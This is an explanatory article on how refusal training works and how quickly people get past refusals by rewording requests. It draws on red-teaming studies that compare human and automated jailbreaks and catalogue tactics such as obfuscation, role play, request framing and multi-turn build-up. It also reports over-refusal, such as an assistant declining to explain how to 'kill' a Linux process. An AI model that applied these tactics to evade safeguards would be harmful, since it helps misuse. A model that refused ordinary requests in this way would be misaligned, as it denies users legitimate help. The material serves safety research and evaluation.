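# Human Rewording as a Jailbreak: How Quickly People Get Past Refusals and What That Shows About Refusal Training

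## What is refusal training, and what does it mean to reword a refused request?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time. In refusal training, developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. The training works best on requests that state a harmful purpose openly. If a person rewords a refused request, gives it a different context, or spreads it over several messages, the model often answers. This takes no programming skill and no access beyond the ordinary chat box.

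A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. Since 2022, researchers have measured how often people find jailbreaks by rewording requests. More recently, they have also measured how much working time this takes.

### How a model learns to refuse

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of refusing. Developers turn it into an assistant through further rounds of training, in which it learns to refuse some requests along with the rest of its behavior as an assistant. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the order of these rounds in some detail.

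Refusal training starts with examples. Meta's annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe answer, then wrote the safe answer the model should give. They worked from a list of risky topics and a list of ways of asking, which included false premises, misspellings, metaphor, role play and languages other than English. The training data therefore included rewording from the start, so its later success cannot be explained by developers never having thought of it.

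Training on these examples is imitation. For a prompt x and a written answer y, the procedure adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula treats a refusal the same way as a recipe or a translation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

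Meta stopped collecting written demonstrations after a few thousand and moved to preference training, because the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators'. In this second round, an annotator writes a provoking prompt, reads several answers from the model and picks the safest. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices. It then scores new answers from the chat model, and training shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Meta gives one before-and-after example, in which an early version wrote a scam email when asked and a version from after this round declined and explained why.

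Training a model only on refusals makes it refuse harmless requests too. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models this way. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples to the training data partly restored the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The best mixtures refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts but still refused 14–23% of harmless ones.

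Preference training involves the same tension. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate sets of human choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring model trained on only one set did much worse than chance when tested on the other. A model trained on both generally favoured helpful answers, but favoured polite refusals when requests were harmful.

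So the developer has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and can err by making it refuse too many or too few. Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Meta's testers built a set of 210 prompts that only look dangerous, including one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and a much larger share of these.

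Whether rewording gets past a refusal depends a good deal on how the model decides what to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's traditional method as a yes-or-no decision about the user's intent, as revealed by the prompt. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two wordings of a technical question about pyrotechnics that asked for exactly the same information. The model fully answered one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious.

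Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and again for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get a substantial one. This is still refusal training in the broad sense, because the model learns to decline plainly harmful requests, but the reward now depends on what the model writes rather than on a judgment of the person asking.

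### Refusals, filters and bans

All of this changes the model itself, but companies also place protections around it, and a blocked user may not be able to tell which protection was responsible. A classifier safeguard is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Account bans work more slowly and are based on a user's record. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before GPT-6 Astra's release, lists the company's layers of protection as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption".

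An attack on the finished product has to get past every layer that is switched on, so measuring refusal training alone requires attacking the bare model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for the bare model in its section on jailbreaks and warns that the production classifiers make the real system much harder to break. The outer layers give little protection to an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, because anyone can run it without them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques also remove such a model's trained refusals with few resources.

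The layers are not perfectly separate. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts the company has flagged as higher risk, so a judgement about the account affects the model's own behaviour.

### A refused request, reworded

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reproduces a mistaken refusal. A user asked how to "kill" a process (stop a running program) on the Linux operating system. The assistant declined to advise on harming "Linux processes or any other living being".

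Suppose the user tries again and asks how to stop a program that has frozen. The user has dropped the violent verb and added an innocent reason, but still wants the same information, and the same command correctly answers both questions.

The user could also have kept the word "kill" and said they were preparing a handout for a beginners' computing class. This is called request framing, which puts a request in a context that makes the model more likely to comply. Or they could have asked what a process is, then how the system ends one, and finally what the command is, so that no single message looked much like the refused one. An attack spread over several messages like this is called a multi-turn attack.

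The refusal in the Linux case was a mistake, which the second answer corrected. When a request is harmful, the mistake is answering the reworded version after correctly refusing the original. Rewording works the same way in both cases, and the problem is awkward partly because people with legitimate questions reword them all the time.

A reworded request counts as a jailbreak only if it keeps the aim of the original. If someone softens a request until the model gives a harmless general reply, they have not jailbroken the model.

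### Measuring success

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures, either on behalf of its owner or for research. Testers usually use the direct request, which is the harmful request stated plainly, as their baseline. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour y and a set of N test prompts as

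ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(x′ᵢ, y)

where x′ᵢ is the model's answer to the i-th prompt and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Take a tester with 200 harmful requests. Put directly, 6 of them get a harmful answer, an ASR of 3%. After the tester rewords each one once, 70 do, which is 35%, and the 32 points between the two figures are the effect of the rewording.

When a tester tries several wordings of each request, the success rate depends on whether they count prompts or requests. If the tester writes five wordings for each of 200 requests and 300 of the 1,000 prompts succeed, the formula gives 30%. But those 300 successes might fall on 120 different requests, in which case an attacker willing to try all five wordings would succeed on 60% of the requests. OpenAI counts by request in its multi-turn tests of Astra, where the model passes only if every attempt the attacker is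 allowed fails.

HarmBench is also the name of the test set that Mazeika and colleagues built, and several later studies draw their requests from it. It holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and 110 that come with an image. They fall into seven subject areas:

- cybercrime
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation
- harassment
- illegal activities
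- general harm

To choose the requests, the researchers summarized the usage policies of four AI companies and wrote requests that would violate them. They then removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. They also wanted some requests that a search engine could not satisfy. One researcher spent ten minutes searching for answers to each of 20 requests from two older test sets and found about half of them online. Searches for answers to 20 of HarmBench's 100 "contextual" requests, which come with a specific background text, found none.

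HarmBench's makers trained a language model to judge the answers to most of its requests. This judge counts an answer as a success if the tested model clearly tried to fulfill the request, even if the result is wrong. The rule sensibly separates a model's safety from its competence, but it means that a HarmBench ASR measures how often an attack gets past refusals and is a poor measure of how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

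The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, sets a harder standard. It looks for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a range of harmful requests to a given system, and the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak covers prompts that get around refusal training, while the institute's is broader and covers attacks on a company's safeguards as a whole, including filters. Its main measure is time to jailbreak, the working time a person needs to find a successful attack, which can therefore include time spent getting past filters.

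### Ordinary language and computed strings

Many published jailbreaks are text that no person would type. The best-known such method, GCG, starts from a harmful request and a target, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. It then searches for characters that make the target more probable, using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. GCG needs a copy of the model's weights, though an attacker can compute a string on one model and try it on another. It is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce one test prompt against a fairly small model.

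Human rewording has none of these requirements. The prompts are readable sentences, and the attacker learns only from the replies. Some automated attacks fall between the two, using one language model to reword requests sent to another. Their prompts can look much like a person's, so they are the natural comparison for how quickly people succeed.

HarmBench covers all of these, and its 18 methods include direct requests and a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Each of the 33 models tested was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all of them.

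### What the first large study found

The first large body of evidence on human attackers came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and make it behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. At each step, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

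The assistant ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types. The first was a plain model given one sample conversation to imitate. The second was given fourteen sample conversations that were helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, in which the model drafted sixteen answers and a scoring model kept only the two it scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF.

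Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks across all models. They could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so each attempt took roughly six minutes or less. We can learn little about refusal training in particular from either figure, because the plain and prompted models had received none.

The result people remembered was that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by an automatic harmlessness score, while the other three types showed no trend. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack at any size, though the researchers thought this was partly because their answers were evasive. The natural conclusion in 2022 was that training with human feedback would protect models better as they got bigger.

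The evidence for this was weaker than the headline implied. The harmlessness score came from the same kind of scoring model that had supplied the reward in training, so the RLHF models were tested on something close to what they had been trained to do. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with model size, and they were not very reliable. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement on how far each had succeeded was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, rising to 0.49 when the question was reduced to yes or no. About 50 of the workers had produced about 80% of the attacks. When the researchers tried the RLHF model themselves, they found that asking it to play a malevolent character was a kind of attack missing from the data they released.

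Later tests did not support this optimism. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no link between size and resistance. They did find large differences between families, which they attributed to training data and methods. The UK AI Security Institute compared models from different developers and found that general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes robustness mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Neither study repeated the 2022 experiment, which kept the training method fixed and used only human attackers.

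## How quickly can a person get past a refusal, and do automated attacks do better?

Many of the six-minute attempts in 2022 were against models with no refusal training. Measuring how quickly people get past real refusals requires deliberately hardened models and skilled attackers. Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services, ran such a test in 2024, and its red teamers beat the automated attacks available then by a wide margin. However, the models were small, and automated attackers have become much stronger since.

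### Half an hour per attacker

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 240 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those on copyright. Two of the defences, RR (representation rerouting) and Gray Swan AI's closed product CYGNET, disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity. DERTA teaches the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start. The researchers added no separate filters.

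The red teamers used an ordinary chat window. They could choose among three settings for how random the model's replies were, but they could not see inside the model or write the opening of its answer. Most had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with university degrees, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

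Each request went first to one red teamer, who had at most 30 minutes and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second red teamer started over without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked the full successes. If the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer made a new attempt, and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the attempts the reviewers had approved.

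GPT-4o could only remove successes from the count, so the human success rates are conservative. It rejected 11.6% of the jailbreaks against RR that people had approved. Without those rejections, the success rate against RR would have been about 58% instead of the published 51.7%.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks with default settings. Four needed only the model's replies, and two, including GCG, used its weights. They also combined the results of the six, counting a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded on it.

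| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (quoted) | 0% (quoted) |

The CYGNET row is not a fair comparison, because Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on that defence. They quoted the zeros from the paper that introduced CYGNET, whose tests may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). On the other three defences, people beat the automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 points.

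The ranking of the defences also depended on the attacker. CYGNET had looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but people broke it more often. A developer who chose between the two on automated scores would have picked the one weaker against human attackers.

The study gives no human success rate for Llama 3 without an added defence, so we can't tell how much harder the defences made it to break. The red teamers' impressions varied. One thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than the ordinary model, while another called it one of the most challenging they had worked on.

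### Counting the attempts that failed

Successful attacks took 12.6 minutes on average against DERTA, 13.9 against RR, 16.5 against CYGNET and 17.3 against LAT. Li and colleagues noticed that a lower success rate did not always mean a longer attack. RR was the hardest of the four to break, but successful attacks on it took less time on average than those on CYGNET or LAT.

This is partly because the averages exclude requests that never produced an accepted jailbreak, which were nearly half of those put to RR. The requests that did produce one were presumably easier, so their mean time is a poor guide to how long an attacker should expect to spend on a request chosen in advance.

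We can correct for this roughly. Suppose one person attacks each request and stops at 30 minutes. If a share s of the attempts succeed, and the successes take m minutes on average, then the average time spent per request is

s·m + (1 − s)·30

For RR this is 0.517 × 13.9 + 0.483 × 30, or about 21.7 minutes. Dividing that by s gives the working time per jailbreak for an attacker who gives up on a request after half an hour and moves on to another.

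| Defence | Mean time of successes (minutes) | Average time per request, with failures | Working time per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERTA | 12.6 | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| RR | 13.9 | 21.7 | 41.9 |
| CYGNET | 16.5 | 20.5 | 29.1 |
| LAT | 17.3 | 20.4 | 27.1 |

RR moves from second fastest to slowest. Its average time per request is only about a minute longer than for CYGNET and LAT, which is too little to make much of. The difference in working time per jailbreak is larger, about 42 minutes against 27 to 29. The red teamers' comments fit this. RR tended to collapse into gibberish when a conversation touched a forbidden subject, and after that they had to start again or go back to an earlier point. (They also thought this would infuriate anyone with a legitimate question.)

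The formula simplifies what happened. Up to three people could work on a request, so some successes came after someone else had already spent time on it, and some failures took more than 30 minutes in total. Other failures may have ended early because the red teamer gave up. The researchers also chose the half-hour limit, and a determined attacker could keep going. These times come from small models from 2024, whereas getting past some commercial systems now takes testers hours.

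A second experiment in the same paper shows more starkly how leaving out failures can affect the results. Li and colleagues applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, to a Llama 3 model. They then used 43 biosecurity questions to test whether attackers could recover that knowledge. The red teamers had no technical background in the subject and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes. So the researchers dropped the time limit, let people choose their questions, and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work.

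Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average. Even if people had solved all 43 questions, those successes would account for less than 15 of the 240 hours. The average leaves out the rest of that time, so on its own it makes the task look about as quick as jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot.

People still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points on these questions. But they succeeded less often here than against any of the HarmBench defences, and Li and colleagues suspect that attackers would need specialist knowledge to do better.

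### Why people did so much better in 2024

Each automated attack had only one turn to succeed, while people could continue the conversation, and 91.62% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The conversations Li and colleagues published average between five and six prompts. The red teamers labeled their successes with seven tactics, one of which works only by spreading a request over several turns.

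We can't tell from the 91.62% figure how many of those requests needed a conversation, because nobody asked the red teamers to try in one message. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, compares the two approaches more directly. It used a program to write single-message attacks with the same harmful aims as its conversations, and found that the conversations exposed more failures.

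*MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method can score higher simply because it has a larger search budget, meaning more chances to try something and change course. This might help explain why conversations win, since Li's red teamers had half an hour and no cap on the number of messages.

The automated attacks of 2024 were also weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked circuit breakers, the method behind RR, with a model that they kept training during the attack. It reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, where six off-the-shelf attacks combined had reached 8.3%.

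That attacking model had help that Li's red teamers lacked. Nasr and colleagues gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and they scored its attempts partly by the probabilities the target assigned to harmful text, which chat users never see. They also allowed it a great deal of computing, because they were testing whether a defence would hold at all, not how hard it was to break. Even so, their result shows that a better program could get through every time, so the 8.3% in the 2024 table applies only to the six programs tested, on their default settings.

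Li and colleagues warned against concluding from their figures that people are better attackers than automated methods. They noted that a time limit restricts a person differently from the way a cap on steps or computing restricts a program. Human red teaming also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost could come out differently. The red teamers varied too, with at least six per defence and no guarantee of equal skill.

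In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on which requests the attacker tries, what counts as success, and what resources and information the attacker has. Two rates are worth comparing only if the probabilities behind them are comparable and the tests measure them accurately. Similarly, a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not be a fair test, however many patients took part.

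In the table's RR row, 51.7% is an estimate of how often a team of up to three trained people, with half an hour each and unlimited messages, gets RR to comply with a request. The 8.3% is an estimate of how often at least one of six stock automated attacks does so in a single turn. Both figures are informative about RR, but the 43-point gap between them combines the effects of human skill, conversation, time and money.

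### Later contests between people and machines

Three later studies compared human and automated attacks on the same sets of targets. They mostly tested something other than refusals of harmful requests, so they provide only indirect evidence about rewording.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website for practising attacks on language models. In a typical puzzle, the model has a secret and instructions not to reveal it. Users who used any automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for users working entirely by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

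Volume probably accounts for a good part of the gap between automated and manual sessions. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. A single attempt succeeded about 2% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight of them would produce at least one success about 15% of the time (1 − 0.98⁸), and 472 would almost always produce one. Real attempts are far from independent, because a script that takes the wrong approach to a puzzle can fail hundreds of times in the same way. But when each attempt takes little effort, a program still has an advantage because it can keep trying after a person would give up.

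The division between manual and automated attacks was also unclear, because 187 of the 347 cases counted as automated mixed scripts with manual work. The mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9%.

Mulla and colleagues also report that people, when they succeeded, were faster than automated attacks, but their numbers are inconsistent. They give median times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly 8, but say people were 5.2 times faster. They also give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for one puzzle, though their table shows no manual successes on it.

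People may well have been faster than automated attacks, but the method was biased towards that result. The researchers had to guess from the logs who was using a script, and their first rule labelled any session of ten requests or fewer as manual, so a script that worked almost at once would have been counted as a person. Mulla and colleagues add that nobody writes a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes, so people mostly automated the harder puzzles.

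Nasr and colleagues compared people with a stronger program. They held an online competition with more than 500 entrants and a first prize of $8,000. The task was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model will read while working for somebody else. This differs from a user rewording a refused request, because here the user has done nothing wrong.

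An automated search was also tested on 29 of the competition's scenarios. It used a language model to repeatedly revise earlier attempts based on the target's responses. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

This compared a crowd with a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions also failed. In the challenges targeting GPT-5 Mini, no more than 1.4% of submissions succeeded. Defenders of a public product can use the 100% figure to judge what hundreds of motivated people can do between them, but it is a poor estimate of one person's chances.

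By July 2026, an automated attacker was well ahead of people at prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced an attacking model trained against other models as they learned to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

Some of that lead came from being able to test drafts on the target. *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that the ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did much better once it could test drafts, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to work that way, did better still.

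The 13% for people in Wallace and colleagues' comparison is an average success rate, while the 100% in Nasr's competition is the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that their result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who might think of kinds of attack it would not generate. GPT-Red's training included getting past refusals of harmful requests, but the comparison with people covers only prompt injection.

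OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the earlier competition against the new model, all of them failed, though the automatic grader wrongly scored one as a success. New attacks by GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. A strong automated attacker can therefore also supply training data, on a scale that human red teamers would struggle to match.

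Cost is a large part of the difference between human and automated attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), another study of prompt injection, seven expert red teamers worked 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 succeeded against at least one model. Including the failed attempts, that is one success per 22 minutes of work, or about $52 each. GPT-Red needed a large investment first, since OpenAI used roughly as much computing to train it as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. After that, extra attacks needed computing time but no paid human labor.

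### Automated attacks on Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated attacks on three much stronger models, all from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1. The study had no human attackers for comparison. Franco, who works at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests and had an open-weight model without refusals write the attacks. Five judge models from different companies reviewed the apparent successes, and each success counted only if at least four of them agreed.

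The strongest attack was a tree search. The attacking model wrote several versions of a request, read the replies, and developed the promising versions for up to three rounds. A second attack, which took less compute, rewrote the request once using some form of persuasion and did not use the reply. A third group of attacks disguised the request in fixed ways, such as encoding the text.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
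|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-time persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of these, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The pooled row averages two attacks on the same requests, so it understates how often an attacker could succeed by trying both. Depending on how much their successes overlapped, at least one of the two attacks worked on 8.5% to 11.5% of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5, and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1.

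In the tree search, a little over half of the successful attacks against each Fable model came in the first round. This is the study's closest measure of speed, and it suggests that an automated attacker usually gets through quickly or not at all. However, the search stopped after three rounds, so the data don't show how many more attacks would have succeeded with more rounds.

Fable 5 scored well against tree search in large part because it often returned empty replies. It did so for 43.9% of the prompts in the two main attacks, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only prompts that got a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against the two models, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.69%) than against Opus 4.8 (3.07%), and its success rate against Fable 5.1 was 9.50%.

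Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was thus the easiest to break on the pooled measure. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time it came out, which may explain some of the difference. Franco is confident that Fable 5.1 was weaker than Fable 5, but not about exactly how much weaker. Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if two of the judges' five votes had been enough.

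The true rates could be higher than the table shows, because the five judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, and no one checked the rest for successes it had missed. The rates could also be lower in a finished product with its own filters and monitoring, which the study did not try to reproduce.

Franco's conclusion that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" seems a little strong, as does the argument that with millions of interactions a day, such rates mean a steady stream of harmful answers. The percentages apply to harmful requests from people actively trying to get past a refusal, which are a small part of ordinary use. Someone with one particular request would also have failed most of the time, since on every model at least 83% of the requests got no harmful answer with either attack. The claim holds better for an attacker who has many requests and does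 not mind which succeed.

These low rates don't show that people would fail too. Franco also ran PAIR, one of the six automated attacks from the 2024 study, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request after each refusal. In incomplete runs, it succeeded 7.66% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 4.70% against Fable 5. Franco gave up on running it against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. In 2024, PAIR had similar success rates against two of the small Llama models, 5.4% for RR and 5.8% for LAT, but Li's human red teamers succeeded on 51.7% and 75.4% of the same requests. The requests, settings and judges differ between the two studies, so we can't use these figures to predict how people would do against the Claude models. Finding out would require timed tests with experienced red teamers.

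## Which kinds of rewording succeed?

Records of successful jailbreaks show which kinds of rewording people use. They are much less useful for finding out which change worked, because most attacks change several things at once. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find that out. In one such experiment, putting a request in the past tense was often enough to get past the refusals of leading models from 2024.

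### Seven tactics from Scale AI's red team

In the 2024 study of hardened Llama models, Li and colleagues asked the red teamers to label each successful attack with one of seven tactics. Scale AI had compiled the list over dozens of commercial projects. The harmless examples below involve a library chatbot told not to reveal the ending of a detective novel.

| Tactic | What the attacker does | Harmless example |
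|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Asks outright | Asks who the murderer is |
| Echoing | Asks the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a statement | Says it was the gardener and asks for more detail |
| Hidden intention | Asks a series of questions that each look innocent | Asks where each character was that night, one at a time |
| Injection | Specifies something the answer must contain | Asks for a plot summary that includes the arrest |
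| Obfuscation | Buries the revealing part in symbols, synonyms, another language or irrelevant text | Asks in Welsh |
| Output format | Asks for a particular form or style | Asks for the last chapter as a limerick |
| Request framing | Adds a context that makes an answer likelier | Says the book club meets in an hour |

Li and colleagues single out direct requests, hidden intention and obfuscation as effective against all four defences. One of these three was the main tactic in 541 of the 685 successful attacks on HarmBench requests, or 79%.

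| Main tactic | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 40 | 26 | 111 | 51 | 228 |
| Obfuscation | 28 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 164 |
| Hidden intention | 32 | 41 | 28 | 48 | 149 |
| The other four | 24 | 54 | 40 | 26 | 144 |

Direct requests had the most successes overall only because of DERTA, where they accounted for more than half. Against the other three defences, obfuscation was slightly ahead, with 132 successes to 121 for hidden intention and 117 for direct requests.

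The jailbreak category "direct request" covers more than the single plain question that testers use as a baseline. Only about 8% of the successful attacks took a single message, so most of the direct requests must have taken several. One red teamer noticed that DERTA sometimes answered after repeated requests, and another advised trying a direct request before anything more roundabout.

### What the counts leave out

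The table counts only successes, so we can't tell how well each tactic worked without also knowing how often it failed. Suppose red teamers tried obfuscation 100 times and succeeded 40 times, and tried echoing 20 times and succeeded 10 times. Obfuscation would appear four times as often in the table, even though echoing had the higher success rate.

The counts also depend on the red teamers' habits and the rules they worked under. One red teamer found a disguised style of input that worked well on CYGNET and used it in many submissions. Another listed a form of injection among the tactics that worked on DERTA, and guessed that the project had banned it because it worked. If that guess is right, injection would have appeared more often had the project still allowed it.

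A more serious problem is that each attack has only one label. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can combine several tactics, as some of their published conversations do. Their echoing example opens with the user claiming to be a professor, and their hidden intention example opens with a story about a relative. Both openings would count as request framing in Scale AI's detailed breakdown of the tactics. An obfuscation example on the paper's first pages also uses a make-believe world where everything means its opposite, which the breakdown lists under request framing too. So the table probably understates how often framing played some part.

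The red teamers sometimes disagreed about what worked. One called direct requests "pretty much unusable" against RR, but direct requests were the most common main tactic in successful attacks on it.

### What practitioners and ordinary users do

Two other studies collected tactics in quite different ways. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for fun or out of curiosity. They did the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They approached people active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included academics, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

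Most of the hobbyists estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Some demonstrated one during the interview. From these conversations, the researchers drew up a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five groups:

- **Language:** writing in code, changing the style, or adding text that looks like a system instruction.
- **Rhetoric:** persuading, distracting, or asking for slightly more each time.
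- **Possible worlds:** describing a place with different rules, or a computer that the model should imitate.
- **Fictionalizing:** asking for a poem or a game, or giving the model a role.
- **Stratagems:** requesting a new answer, starting a fresh conversation, or asking the model itself for suggestions.

Some of these involve no rewording. A person who regenerates an answer sends the same words again and relies on the randomness in the model's replies.

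Inie and colleagues mostly chose not to report how many people used each technique, because they wanted to map the range of what people do. A trick that one person mentioned therefore looks the same in their list as one that everybody used. They also warn that particular techniques tend to go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them.

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied what ordinary users had typed. From two large public collections of chatbot conversations, they took the single-message ones that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then kept only the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a small model with light safety training.

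The researchers read around 200 of these prompts and identified 35 tactics by hand. (The match with the 35 techniques from the interviews is a coincidence.) GPT-4 then searched all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses of a tactic, which the researchers sorted into 5,688 groups by how similar their definitions were. The number of groups depends on the similarity threshold they chose, so it isn't a natural count of the ways to reword a request.

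This study's most useful figure may be its average of about six tactics per prompt. GPT-4 was instructed to list every tactic it could find, which probably raised the number, but the average is still far above the single label that each attack received in the Scale AI study.

### Where the three lists agree

The same few ideas appear in all three lists, often under different headings.

| What the attacker does | Scale AI's red team | Interviews | Chat logs |
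|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a character to play | Request framing | Roleplaying | Assigning a personality |
| Claims a position or job that justifies the request | Request framing | Roleplaying | False professional pretext |
| Asks for a poem, script or other unusual form | Output format | Switching genres | Surrogate modality |
| Replaces the revealing words with a code | Obfuscation | Code and encode | Coded language |
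| Builds up over several messages | Hidden intention | Persuasion | Absent |

The last row is empty for the chat logs because Jiang and colleagues used only single-message conversations. We therefore can't learn from their list how often ordinary users build up to a request gradually.

This agreement is good evidence that people use these kinds of rewording, but the lists are not fully independent. At least one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked for Scale AI, and Li and colleagues cite both of the other studies. Many of the attackers also learned from one another, and several interviewees said they had picked up ideas from prompts others had posted online.

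The headings overlap because each list mixes different ways of describing an attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) discuss this problem in *SoK*, which compares 44 earlier classification schemes and sets of labels from research on prompt injection. Their scheme separates how the attacker builds the text, how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. It classes spreading an attack over several messages as delivery and giving the model a role as construction.

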